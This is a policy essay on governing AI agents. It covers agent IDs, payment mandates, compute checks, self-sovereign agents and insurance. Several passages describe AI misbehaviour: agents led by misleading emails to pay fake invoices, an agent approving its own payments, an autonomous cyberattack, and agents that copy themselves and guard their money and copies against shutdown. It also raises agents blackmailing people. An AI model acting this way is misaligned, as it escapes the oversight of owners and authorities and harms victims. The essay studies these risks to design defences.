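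The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the danger lies in closed models, because each is only a few terabytes of data that one employee with the wrong intentions could leak. Open models, antirez argues, come out after testing and after similar hosted models have been in use for some time. Open models do lag by 3 to 12 months, but the testing is more doubtful, since only one of the ten popular model families came with a report on harmful fine-tuning. A leaked model would also not have been prepared for public release, which is a reason to filter the training data of closed models as well.

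The two sides disagree less about methods than the argument in July suggested. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. antirez accepts that developers could leave dangerous branches of science out of the training data while keeping a model useful. They still disagree mainly about what should happen when a very capable model fails its tests and a foreign competitor is about to release something similar. Withholding the model achieves little if the competitor goes ahead, but it could achieve a great deal if several leading developers applied the same test. Most of those developers are currently in China.

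### When the model is safe and the configuration is not

Most of these proposals are about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. An agent can pay a fake invoice or forward a password without rare knowledge. A misleading email can trigger the payment if the agent has a payment tool and permission to use it without asking. No filter could remove the necessary information from the training data, because many owners want an agent to pay invoices and forward messages.

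Hu and Rong argue that the framework and its settings determine an agent's behaviour more than the model does. Changing them takes hours, and one model can power thousands of agents that behave quite differently. DeepSeek accepts part of this in its policy. The company says that risk also depends on a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and where people deploy it, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai.

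A release rule can still reduce accidents by requiring a developer to train the model to be cautious before releasing it. Unlike an attacker, the parent with the school emails has no reason to remove that caution. Safeguards that are useless against a determined attacker may therefore last for years in an ordinary owner's copy, unless the owner accidentally weakens them by fine-tuning the model for another purpose.

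The benefit of better training depends on whether the added caution carries over to the riskiest configurations. In the earlier example of a million agents, the riskiest 0.1% cause about 91% of the 200 failures a year. Making every agent ten times safer would cut the total to 20, but making only the ordinary agents ten times safer would leave it at about 184.

A useful release test would deliberately put the model in bad configurations. The developer could connect it to simulated bank accounts and mailboxes, let it act without asking, fill its memory with misleading notes, and then measure how often it causes harm. Regulators could require developers to include the results in the model's documentation, so that owners and agent framework makers know which settings are dangerous. DeepSeek's policy would already require a statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for release.

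The developer would still have to guess which configurations to test, since owners and their agents keep changing them long after release. Framework makers have more influence over configurations because they decide whether a new agent asks before making a payment.

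## The case for controlling payment, identity and compute

The third position starts from the fact that owners can reconfigure their agents but not a bank, a card network or a cloud company. If a framework maker releases an agent that asks for approval before every payment, the owner can turn that check off. Nobody can inspect millions of agents on private computers, but an agent usually needs money, an account or a lot of computing power to do something consequential, and few organisations supply these. Each supplier can check or refuse the agent at that point, whatever its model or configuration.

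Kolt (2026) reaches a similar view from agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. The usual ways to control a human representative are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts these will work on software that makes decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and hold somebody liable for them.

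A check at a chokepoint could limit harm even if nobody knows the failure rate. The hypothetical guarantee on unauthorised payments requires a failure rate that nobody can yet measure on real agent tasks. But if card networks refused any agent's payment over $1,000 unless the owner had just approved that exact purchase, the guarantee would hold for card payments at any failure rate. This assumes that the network can tell an agent from a person and that the agent can't fake the approval.

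Agents can cause many harms without any of these services, though. An agent can forward a private email from the mailbox its owner has already connected, or delete a folder on the computer it runs on.

### How an agent would get an ID

In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators met for two days to work on infrastructure for agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the resulting proposals later that month. They point to a recent cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but they might not be able to trace an attack if the person behind it tried to stay anonymous.

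Under the proposal, the owner first registers the agent with a third-party registry. The registry records the agent's principal, the person or company legally responsible for it, and issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. In identity standards, "pairwise" means each website gets a different identifier for the same agent, so two websites can't combine their records.

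The registry also stores an agent profile, which would normally include the models the agent uses, the tests those models have gone through, the company that provides the agent, the principal's name, and what the agent may do and who approved it. Other fields could describe the agent's goals.

Whoever deals with the agent then decides how much to check. A shop selling a $24 calculator to the parent from the school example might ignore the agent's identity. A forum might confirm only that the agent has a PPID. A bank might ask for the principal's name and proof of authorisation before opening an account. Hadfield and colleagues also want stricter requirements for agents that rent AI chips or order biological materials.

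Finally, a neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and disclose it only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm. If the parent's agent flooded the forum with spam, the forum would have a PPID but no name, so it would have to go through the registry to find out whom to hold responsible.

Hadfield and colleagues think this could start without a new law or government body, because the necessary technical standards exist or are on the way. But a shop gains little by asking for an ID that few agents have, and an owner gains little by registering an agent while few shops ask. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) tries to solve this problem with different levels of registration. Basic registration would only assign an identifier, standard registration would bring legal protections, and full registration would require the owner to post a bond, which is money available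 to pay for damage. Werbach expects the resulting information to make agents insurable, which would give insurers their own reasons to demand registration.

### Copied and merged agents

The idea is a few years old. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company running it, with an "agent card" for further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, worked out how such IDs might function. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan also led, treats them as one part of a larger system and compares them to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor or restrict individual programs. In February 2026, Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* argued for registering autonomous agents.

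Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that malfunctions and disrupts several websites. Each website can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. With a shared ID, all the websites can report the same agent to the company that runs it, and the company can shut it down. The August proposal gives up some of this traceability for privacy. If every website has a different PPID for the agent, only the registry can tell that ten complaints concern one agent, so the registry would have to collect complaints as well as names.

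Copying makes IDs harder to design. Chan and colleagues suggest these rules:

- An agent that a user reloads from a saved state keeps its ID.
- If a conversation splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- A system built from several agents gets a new ID with links to all of them.
- A fine-tuned version gets a new system identifier, linked to the old one.

These rules rely on a company that runs the agents and notices when a user creates a new one. Even then, a user can paste an old conversation into a new session without the two being linked. Chan and colleagues leave agents that people run for themselves to future work. Hadfield and colleagues say that an ID system must follow agents as they fork, clone and merge, and must work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't describe a mechanism for doing this.

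The problem is easy to reproduce with an open agent. An owner who copies OpenClaw's home folder to a second computer has two agents with the same memory and persona. If the folder contains the agent's secret key, they also have the same ID, and the registry can't detect the duplicate. A fingerprint of the model's weights can't distinguish them either, because all agents from one release share it, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. The paper favors identifiers that software can generate cryptographically, without a central provider. These are certain to be unique, but an owner can generate a thousand as easily as one, so they don't by themselves establish who is responsible.

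This may matter less than it seems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from a "thick" kind. For thin identity, two copies with one ID are harmless, since both lead to the same parent. The copies become a problem when someone wants to stop the faulty one and leave the other running. Merging is harder even for thin identity. If two neighbours combine their agents, the result has two principals, but the August profile has room for one "ultimate legal person". (Agents with no owner at all are a separate problem.)

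### One purchase, step by step

Payment is further along than identity because companies are already building payment systems for agents. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* starts from the fact that today's payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies who must sign and check what.

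Suppose the school tells parents to buy a calculator. The parent asks the agent to find one for at most $30, then goes to work. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the goods and one for the payment. They contain the limits, preferably a short expiry time, and the agent's public key, which others can use to check its signatures.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, shows the limits to the parent, who signs them. This software must not contain a language model.
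3. The agent chooses a calculator for $24, and the shop sends it a signed record of the order.
4. The agent fills in two "closed mandates" for this order and signs them with its own key. Both are bound to a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the parent's payment details, and sometimes to the card network. They check the signatures and compare the payment with the limits. If everything matches, the agent receives a payment credential. If not, it receives an error.
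6. The shop checks the mandates for the goods in the same way, and its payment processor checks that the credential is meant for this order. Both decisions produce signed receipts.

The credential provider, the card network, the shop and the payment processor can each refuse a purchase. All these checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, even at a company that uses language models for other things. If a malicious email caused the agent to try to spend $500 on gift cards, the purchase would fail at step 5 or 6, however easy the model was to manipulate. If the parent later disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what each party saw.

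Loose limits weaken the protection. If the parent had signed a mandate to pay any school invoice up to $1,000, a fake invoice for $900 could pass every check. Owners will be tempted to sign loose mandates because they use agents to avoid having to approve everything. But even a loose mandate caps the loss. If a million owners each signed limits of $200 a month and nothing got around them, the agents could misspend at most $200 million a month. That is a high upper limit on population risk, but it can be calculated without knowing how often agents fail.

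To stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, the specification forbids it to present the mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule looks weak for open agents because it relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that keeps a record of used mandates could enforce the rule more reliably. The trusted surface also looks weak. OpenClaw's commands run with the full rights of the owner's user account by default, so if the approval screen is on the same computer, the agent might be able to press the button itself. Putting the approval screen on a separate phone would be safer.

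### What a bank or network can freeze

The AP2 specification has no procedure for freezing an agent, although an open mandate can expire. Instead, the companies around the protocol can freeze an agent. A bank can block the parent's card, and a credential provider can stop issuing credentials.

Mastercard's "agentic tokens" allow a narrower freeze. An agent uses one of these digital credentials in place of the card number. The bank can cancel the token and leave the card working, so the parent can still buy groceries. Mastercard is also adding Verifiable Intent to its Agent Pay service. Verifiable Intent is a cryptographic proof of what the consumer authorised, and it has much the same purpose as AP2's mandates.

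Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a shop check whether it is dealing with an agent that Visa has approved. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the agent adds a signature to each request. The shop reconstructs the text the agent should have signed and checks the signature against the agent's public key. The signed message can also include the agent's intent, such as looking up or buying a particular product. According to VentureBeat, shops or their infrastructure providers check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Visa could therefore cut an agent off from every participating shop by removing its entry from the registry.

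A registry of this kind suits a company with one shopping agent and millions of users. It is less clear what an entry would mean for OpenClaw, because approving the framework wouldn't cover the model, skills and permissions that an owner adds afterwards. AP2 is more flexible because it lets a verifier rely on either a list of trusted agent providers or the user's credential, so in principle an owner could authorise a home-made agent that no company has vetted.

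### Paying without an account

Other companies want agents to pay with as few checks as possible. The best-known method is x402, named after code 402, "Payment Required", which web servers have long been able to send but have seldom used. Cloudflare's *x402* describes an exchange that begins when an agent requests something, such as a weather report or an hour of computing. The server replies with code 402, a price, an accepted currency and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. The server, or a "facilitator" acting for it, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain. The agent needs no account, session or access key with the seller.

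The currency is usually a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar. Fachler, writing for the blockchain network Stellar, presents x402 as a solution to the problem that agents usually can't pay on their own, because a human has to enter billing details. Supporters of chokepoints consider that human step a safeguard.

| | Card payment under AP2 | Stablecoin payment through x402 |
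|---|---|---|
| What the owner signs | the purchase, or limits on it | nothing beyond giving the agent a funded wallet |
| Who can refuse | credential provider, card network, shop, payment processor | the seller, and a facilitator if there is one |
| What someone can freeze | the card, its token or the owner's account | coins at a particular address, if the issuer is willing |
| How to undo a payment | refund or card dispute | only if the seller sends the money back |

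Hadfield and colleagues say that cryptocurrencies lack a barrier to entry, an identity layer, reversible transactions and oversight. This is a little too strong for stablecoins. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a gateway that collects many small x402 payments, verifies them and settles them in bulk. This puts an organisation that could refuse a payment between the payer and the recipient. Issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can also freeze coins at a given address, but they would have to know which address belongs to a faulty agent. A currency such as bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze coins.

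Checking an agent's spending limits matters more than which currency it uses. AP2 leaves the means of payment open, so an owner could also sign a mandate that sets limits for a stablecoin wallet. But an agent with a card number and a web browser can fill in an ordinary checkout form, in which case there is no mandate to check.

### How much of this is in use

By late 2026 the large card networks had built most of the systems needed for agent payments, but few people were using them. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Visa listed two new tools for sellers, Agent Score and Agent Directory, a framework for making agents' payments transparent, and partnerships with OpenAI and Meta. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that by October Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months. But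 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that for the coming year "it all remains very small" beside the rest of the business. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and did not disclose how many came from agents.

Mastercard planned to equip all its US cardholders for Agent Pay by mid-November 2025, but that does not show how often agents use their cards. In July 2026 Mastercard cited an estimate that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of the average online purchase. In October Mastercard still wanted agents to pay with tokenised versions of the cards consumers already have, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

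Stablecoin payments are also growing. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments by agents on one blockchain, Base. That is about one for every 2,000 transactions Visa handles in a year. The number of payments is a poor guide to the money involved, because the x402 payment protocol suits purchases of a cent or less.

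None of these figures separates open agents from agents that companies host. Visa's partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which suggests that hosted agents come first. Visa CLI, an agent wallet, may suit open agents better, because "CLI" normally stands for command-line interface and OpenClaw routinely runs commands. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa announced a new version of the wallet on 22 November.

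Visa expects automatic invoice payments to be among the first uses to catch on commercially. They are also an obvious target for fraud, because the agent reads a document from an outsider and then sends money to the account named in it.

### What one agent costs to run

Computing power is a useful chokepoint only if agents need more of it than their owners have at home, and a rough estimate shows that some agents don't.

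Suppose an agent does 50 runs a day and calls its model four times per run, as in the school example. Assume each prompt is 10,000 tokens, because the framework resends the instructions and history every time, and each reply is 300 tokens. The agent then reads 2 million tokens a day and writes 60,000.

A small open-weight model might have 8 billion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 4 gigabytes. The text in progress needs another gigabyte or two, so the model fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. If the laptop reads 500 tokens a second and writes 20, the day's work takes about two hours. At 100 watts while working, 10 watts while idle and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 8 cents a day.

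If a large hosted model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the same work costs $10 a day for reading and $1.50 for writing. Many providers charge much less for text they have just processed. If reading in the last three calls of each run costs a tenth of the normal price, the total falls from $11.50 to $4.75 a day.

| | Small model at home | Large hosted model |
|---|---|---|
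| Hardware the owner needs | laptop with 16 GB of memory | almost any computer |
| Running cost per month | about $2.50 | about $345, or $140 with the discount |
| Cost of an $800 laptop spread over four years | about $17 a month | little or nothing extra |
| Companies that could refuse service | none | the model's host |

These prices are assumptions, and an owner who connects a flat-rate subscription may pay less. But the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it. Anyone with a fairly modern laptop can run an agent for the price of a coffee each month without any cloud company knowing.

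Large open-weight models are more capable than the small one, but they need much more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so it needs eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour per processor, renting them costs about $17,500 a month. If 500 agents shared them, each agent's owner would pay $35 a month. Most people who want a very capable open agent will therefore depend on somebody else's hardware, and whoever owns that hardware will have a chance to check the agents running on it.

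### Checks on people who rent computers

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for companies that rent out computing power. Providers would verify the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount and report high-risk cases to the US government. One advantage over restricting chip sales is that a cloud company can suspend access at any time, while a chip is hard to take back once sold.

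In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. They argued that providers already have much of the information they need. A provider can often tell from billing records and technical measurements whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used, without reading the customer's data.

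The US government tried to put part of this into law. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect and verify the names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses of foreign customers. The companies would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. They would have to question every customer to find out who was foreign. The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 but had issued no final rule more than a year later. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI that was the basis for the requirement to report training. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

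Even if it had taken effect, such a rule would have done little about agents, because it was designed for the training of large models. The 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token, so the agent in the estimate above uses about 1.2 × 10^19 a year. A million such agents together would take more than eight years to reach the threshold.

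A check aimed at agents would have to apply to small customers, and its value would depend on what the provider can see. A company that rents out bare machines knows who pays, which machine they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It can't easily tell an agent that reads school emails from one that sends fraudulent ones.

A model host sees an agent's prompts, so it could recognise OpenClaw by the standard files in them and notice when the agent is about to pay a suspicious invoice. The same is true of a company that hosts open-weight models for others. The host could ask for an agent ID before it answers, or refuse to serve an agent that other companies have reported. But resellers often pass on many people's prompts through one account, which hides the individual owners. Hosts also know less about their customers than banks know about theirs, as Anthropic's worldwide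 shutdown of two models in June showed.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

An agent that reads its owner's mail and does the shopping leaves a trail that reveals a lot about the owner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's activities and their timing could be enough to identify someone, that websites could track an ID as they track a cookie, and that attackers or overreaching governments could obtain the database linking IDs to names. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

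Hadfield and colleagues answer with separate pseudonyms for each website, strict limits on data collection, escrow and due process. These measures should protect the parent reasonably well from shops and advertisers, but much less well from a hostile state, because somebody still holds the names and due process depends on the local courts. Political activists who use open-weight models to avoid dependence on a provider would be right to hesitate before registering.

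Requiring IDs could also exclude people. Chan and colleagues warn that services could lock out owners who run their own agents or force them to use a company's hosted agent instead. An identity check would then effectively ban open agents. Scoring users by traits that correlate with fraud could also deny service to people who had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend requiring IDs only where the stakes are high, such as for large payments, and letting agents without one continue at a limited rate.

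For owners who do want an ID, they suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates that secure websites. Let's Encrypt is an encouraging precedent, but it confirms only that the applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds. Tying an agent to a legal person means checking a passport or a company record, which costs money and shuts out people without papers.

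The concentration that makes a chokepoint effective also gives its owner power over everyone who needs it. If shops trust only the agents on Visa's list, Visa can decide which agents may shop, and it earns money from the payments. Visa and Mastercard used similar power in December 2010, when they stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents but had not been convicted of anything. The August proposal reduces this power by making checks optional and relying on shared industry standards instead of a single state register, and AP2 gives users the option of relying on their own credential instead of a network's approval of the agent. Neither measure helps if every shop adopts one company's list as the standard.

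Hadfield and colleagues warn that if banks make it too hard for agents to operate, the agents may turn to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. Extending identity checks to the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly, so they suggest that developers start by training models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it.

Like other safeguards in open weights, this would do more to prevent accidents than to stop determined owners. It could keep an agent from switching to a crypto wallet on its own because a card payment failed. More owners will probably switch on purpose if the regulated route is awkward. A parent who can approve the purchase of a calculator with one tap has little reason to open a crypto wallet, but a parent whose bank rejects every agent might open one.

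## The case that no guarantee is available

Every control described so far needs somebody, such as a developer, a bank or a cloud company, to apply it. Some people expect some agents to escape all these controls, and conclude that policy should concentrate on limiting the damage. In *On the loose* (2026), an essay on the website Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball calls such agents inevitable and argues that no regulation will prevent them.

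Even perfect testing would not support a guarantee if people deliberately release agents and then abandon them. A tester might measure the failure rate of every agent that has an owner, but the result would not cover the abandoned ones.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Ball distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were rogue, but their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so staff could have switched them off. A sovereign agent would keep its weights on several companies' machines and pay for its own computing power.

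Ball has several reasons to expect this. Businesses want agents that can work for long periods, buy what they need and adapt when something breaks, and these abilities would also help an agent survive alone. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to protect its money, passwords and spare copies, because losing them would keep it from reaching the goal. One developer might train this tendency out of its own models but can't do the same for every other company's models. Finally, Ball has met people, some with considerable resources, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents deliberately. This last reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on an accident or a failure of training.

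Ball sees the cost of computing as the only natural limit on how many such agents there could be. They could do freelance work online, but he expects competition to push the pay down until it barely covers their costs. Crime may pay better, for example if an agent searched huge data sets for signs of secret affairs and blackmailed the people involved.

For this reason he opposes a complete ban. If no lawful business may deal with ownerless agents, they can earn money only through crime, and he compares the likely result to the War on Drugs. He would instead give every agent a permanent identifier and tie most agents to a human user. Authorities could then blacklist ownerless agents that commit crimes and freeze their assets, while lawful ones could trade. By default, an ownerless agent still couldn't buy a house or operate a bulldozer.

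The threat of a freeze only deters an agent that has something to lose. Suppose a fraud would bring in $1,000, with a 30% chance that the authorities catch the agent and take both the proceeds and its savings. An agent with $5,000 in savings would lose $800 on average by attempting the fraud, while one with $500 would gain $550. If lawful work pays as badly as Ball expects, many agents will have too little saved for the threat to deter them.

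### Four levels of independence

Ball takes the idea of self-sovereignty from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by the computer scientist Dawn Song. The paper defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can acquire and spend resources to keep itself running, and can plan and act online without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without supervision, pays its own running costs, moves or copies itself between machines, and changes its methods when conditions change. An agent can acquire these properties one at a time, which gives four levels.

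| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it | Examples by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry out long tasks with tools, at a sponsor's expense | ending the program or cancelling its access | many, including OpenClaw |
| 2 | earn at least as much as it costs to run | shutting down the machine or account it depends on | partial |
| 3 | rent new machines and copy itself onto them | removing copies faster than it makes them | partial |
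| 4 | also rewrite and test its own code and strategies | nothing that one organisation can do alone | none |

Level 2 begins when expected income covers the cost of the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The agent on a large hosted model in the earlier estimate would have to earn at least $345 a month. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, which would be enough if every week went as well. But in a 2025 test on realistic freelance projects, leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That figure is probably out of date.

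*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes two partial cases. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. But it depended on a social media account that the platform could have suspended, and it hadn't earned the money through regular work. Spore.fun went further, with agents that sell their own digital tokens, pay for their own computing, and produce offspring when the total value of their tokens passes a threshold. They have reached five generations, and the people who launched them can't shut them down. Qu and colleagues consider these projects fragile because most have only one source of income, usually a joke currency.

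Level 3 depends on whether agents copy themselves faster than hosting companies remove the copies. Suppose each copy makes another every 10 days on average, and the companies take 20 days on average to find and remove a copy. The population then grows by about 5% a day, so 100 copies become about 9,000 in three months. If the companies cut the average removal time to just under a week, the population shrinks by about 5% a day, and only about one copy is left after three months.

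Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably right, but population risk depends heavily on prevalence, and near the threshold a modest improvement in detection could change prevalence ten-thousandfold.

### Nobody to hold responsible

Even a agent that is easy to find may leave nobody to blame. Suppose an agent like those on Spore.fun emails a fake invoice to the parent from the school example, and the parent's own agent pays it. Hu and Rong trace responsibility through six technical layers:

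- The companies that own the cables carry traffic without regard to its content.
- Internet providers pass on encrypted messages that they can't read.
- The operators who maintain the blockchain process every valid payment, and may face penalties if they refuse one.
- An automated marketplace matches the agent with somebody's spare hardware, whose owner can't see what it is running.
- The work takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the manufacturer can't open remotely.
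- The agent made the decision, but it isn't a legal person, so no court can fine or imprison it.

Each provider has a fair reason to disclaim what happens in the layers above, so accountability "systematically evaporates". Political theorists call a similar difficulty in large organisations the problem of many hands, where everyone contributes to a bad outcome but nobody contributes enough to deserve the blame. An investigator in an organisation can at least follow the chain of command, but these layers belong to strangers who have no such chain connecting them.

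Finding a culprit may not help either. In their other paper, on decentralised AI, Hu and Rong give the example of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, and the program kept running.

Most open agents are not like this. The parent's OpenClaw runs on the parent's laptop, and the parent can stop it by closing the lid. Hu and Rong also say that making a system impossible to override is a design choice, so builders could leave a way to intervene. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share their income with their developers, which would give investigators a person to look for.

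### Limiting the damage

Casper and Mindermann made societal resilience a separate research priority in 2026, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience can lower population risk without changing the failure rate. In the earlier example, agents made 180 unauthorised payments a year, each of $1,000. If banks held every first payment to a new recipient for a day, and owners noticed and cancelled 80% of the unauthorised ones, annual losses would fall from $180,000 to $36,000, the same reduction as cutting every agent's failure rate by 80%.

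Monitoring can show when things are getting worse, even if nobody knows how many agents exist. Suppose owners report one in ten of those payments to a shared database, an average of 1.5 reports a month, and a faulty skill then triples the rate of payments. An alarm triggered by five reports in a month would have a 47% chance of going off in each month after the change, compared with 2% in an ordinary month. Researchers would therefore probably notice within two months, provided owners kept reporting the same share of payments. Qu and colleagues suggest looking for self-replicating agents by watching for unusual patterns in automated server rental.

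When an agent fails, somebody has to respond. Companies with cyber insurance can call a hotline at any hour, and the insurer sends lawyers and investigators. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a similar service for agents, with engineers who can isolate a faulty agent or return it to a safe state during an incident. They warn that many failures are silent, because the agent appears to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. A bank can pay people to look for such failures, but few private owners will.

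Hardening the targets works against any agent, including one with no owner. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws in its Firefox browser and released 423 fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Casper and Mindermann also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide, to make it harder to turn a design for a dangerous virus into a real one.

### How insurance works when agents fail separately

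Insurance pays the victims and gives owners a financial reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that is roughly

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of one per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments account for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once.

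An agent that does 50 runs a day completes 18,250 a year. With a failure rate of 10^-8 and a loss of $1,000 per failure, its expected loss is 18 cents a year, and a 20% margin brings the premium to 23 cents. A million owners would pay about $228,000 in total and claim about $182,500. If agents fail independently, claims would exceed premiums in fewer than one year in a thousand. (Administration would cost more than 23 cents, so a real policy would have to cover larger risks.)

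Claims would also provide information that tests can't. After one year with about 180 claims, the insurer would know the average failure rate to within about 15% without running any tests.

However, the price should depend on the configuration. In the earlier mixture, the expected loss is about 2 cents a year for 99.9% of owners and about $180 for the riskiest 0.1%. A flat premium based on the average would charge the careful owners 11 times their expected loss, and they might reasonably leave. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes the same problem with flat prices for business agents, where customers who process documents subsidise those who run financial operations. Trout and colleagues want model providers to supply usage data so that insurers can tell customers apart, but no provider has such data for an agent that runs on a local model.

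### When one fault reaches every customer

Now suppose the losses have a common cause, a faulty update that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 18,250 owners $1,000 each. The expected loss is still $182,500 a year, so the formula gives the same 23-cent premium before any adjustment for simultaneous claims. The insurer pays nothing in most years, but in a year with a faulty update it owes $18.25 million, or 80 years' worth of premiums.

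Signing up more customers makes independent losses more predictable, but here doubling the number of customers would double the bill. The insurer has to keep about $18 million available. If investors expect an 8% annual return on that money, keeping it available costs about $1.46 per owner, eight times the expected loss.

Insurers call this accumulation risk, and business agents are quite exposed to it. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, although most developers keep a second provider as a backup. Insurers currently protect themselves by excluding large failures at model providers and capping payouts in the tens of millions of dollars. A policy may therefore cover one agent's mistake but not a fault in the model that affects every customer.

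Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion. Beyond that, governments would have to pay. Nuclear accidents in the United States are covered in a similar way. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays the next $13 billion, and the government would have to pay anything beyond that. This arrangement determines who pays for a disaster, but it doesn't limit its size.

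Insurance is also a poor fit for Ball's sovereign agents. The pricing method in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* excludes agents that improve themselves or invent new goals, because no comparable history of losses exists. An agent without an owner also has nobody to buy the policy, unless the law makes the agent pay for its own cover, an option Qu and colleagues discuss.

### Is it really inevitable?

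One reader commented on Ball's essay that it was outrageous for people at AI companies to keep calling the danger inevitable while saying they could stop only if someone made them. The objection has some merit, because Ball's prediction is partly about what developers and governments will choose to do, and people who believe it may do less to keep it from coming true. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them.

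Ball could answer that one careless company or one determined enthusiast is enough to produce a sovereign agent. That supports the claim that some sovereign agents will exist, but not that there will be many. He says he is very uncertain about their number, and that there may be comparatively few if operating independently turns out to be unprofitable. Developers and hosting companies can influence the number by making models less likely to copy themselves and by removing copies quickly.

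A more serious objection is that resilience comes too late for irreversible harm. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a private email to a stranger the way a bank can return a payment. On a much larger scale, Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone, and note that no institution can insure against human extinction. Societies also learn resilience largely by recovering from failures, and Casper and Mindermann point out that there are few chances to practise. They recommend using today's smaller incidents to prepare, which is sensible but assumes that the worst incident won't come early.

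Ball's own remedy also relies on chokepoints. He would probably forbid anonymous accounts with access to large-scale cloud computing, and freezing an agent's assets requires somebody who holds them. So he and the supporters of chokepoints disagree mainly about how much to expect from chokepoints. The Tornado Cash case supports both sides. Sanctions left the program running, but Hu and Rong cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced the amount of money passing through it, because the companies around it complied.

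Sovereign agents may even be more exposed to such pressure than ordinary ones. An agent on its owner's laptop never has to rent a computer, but a sovereign agent has to keep paying for its computing, and someone could refuse each time. It could avoid this by using anonymous marketplaces or by stealing computing power from other people's machines, which is another reason to make those machines more secure.

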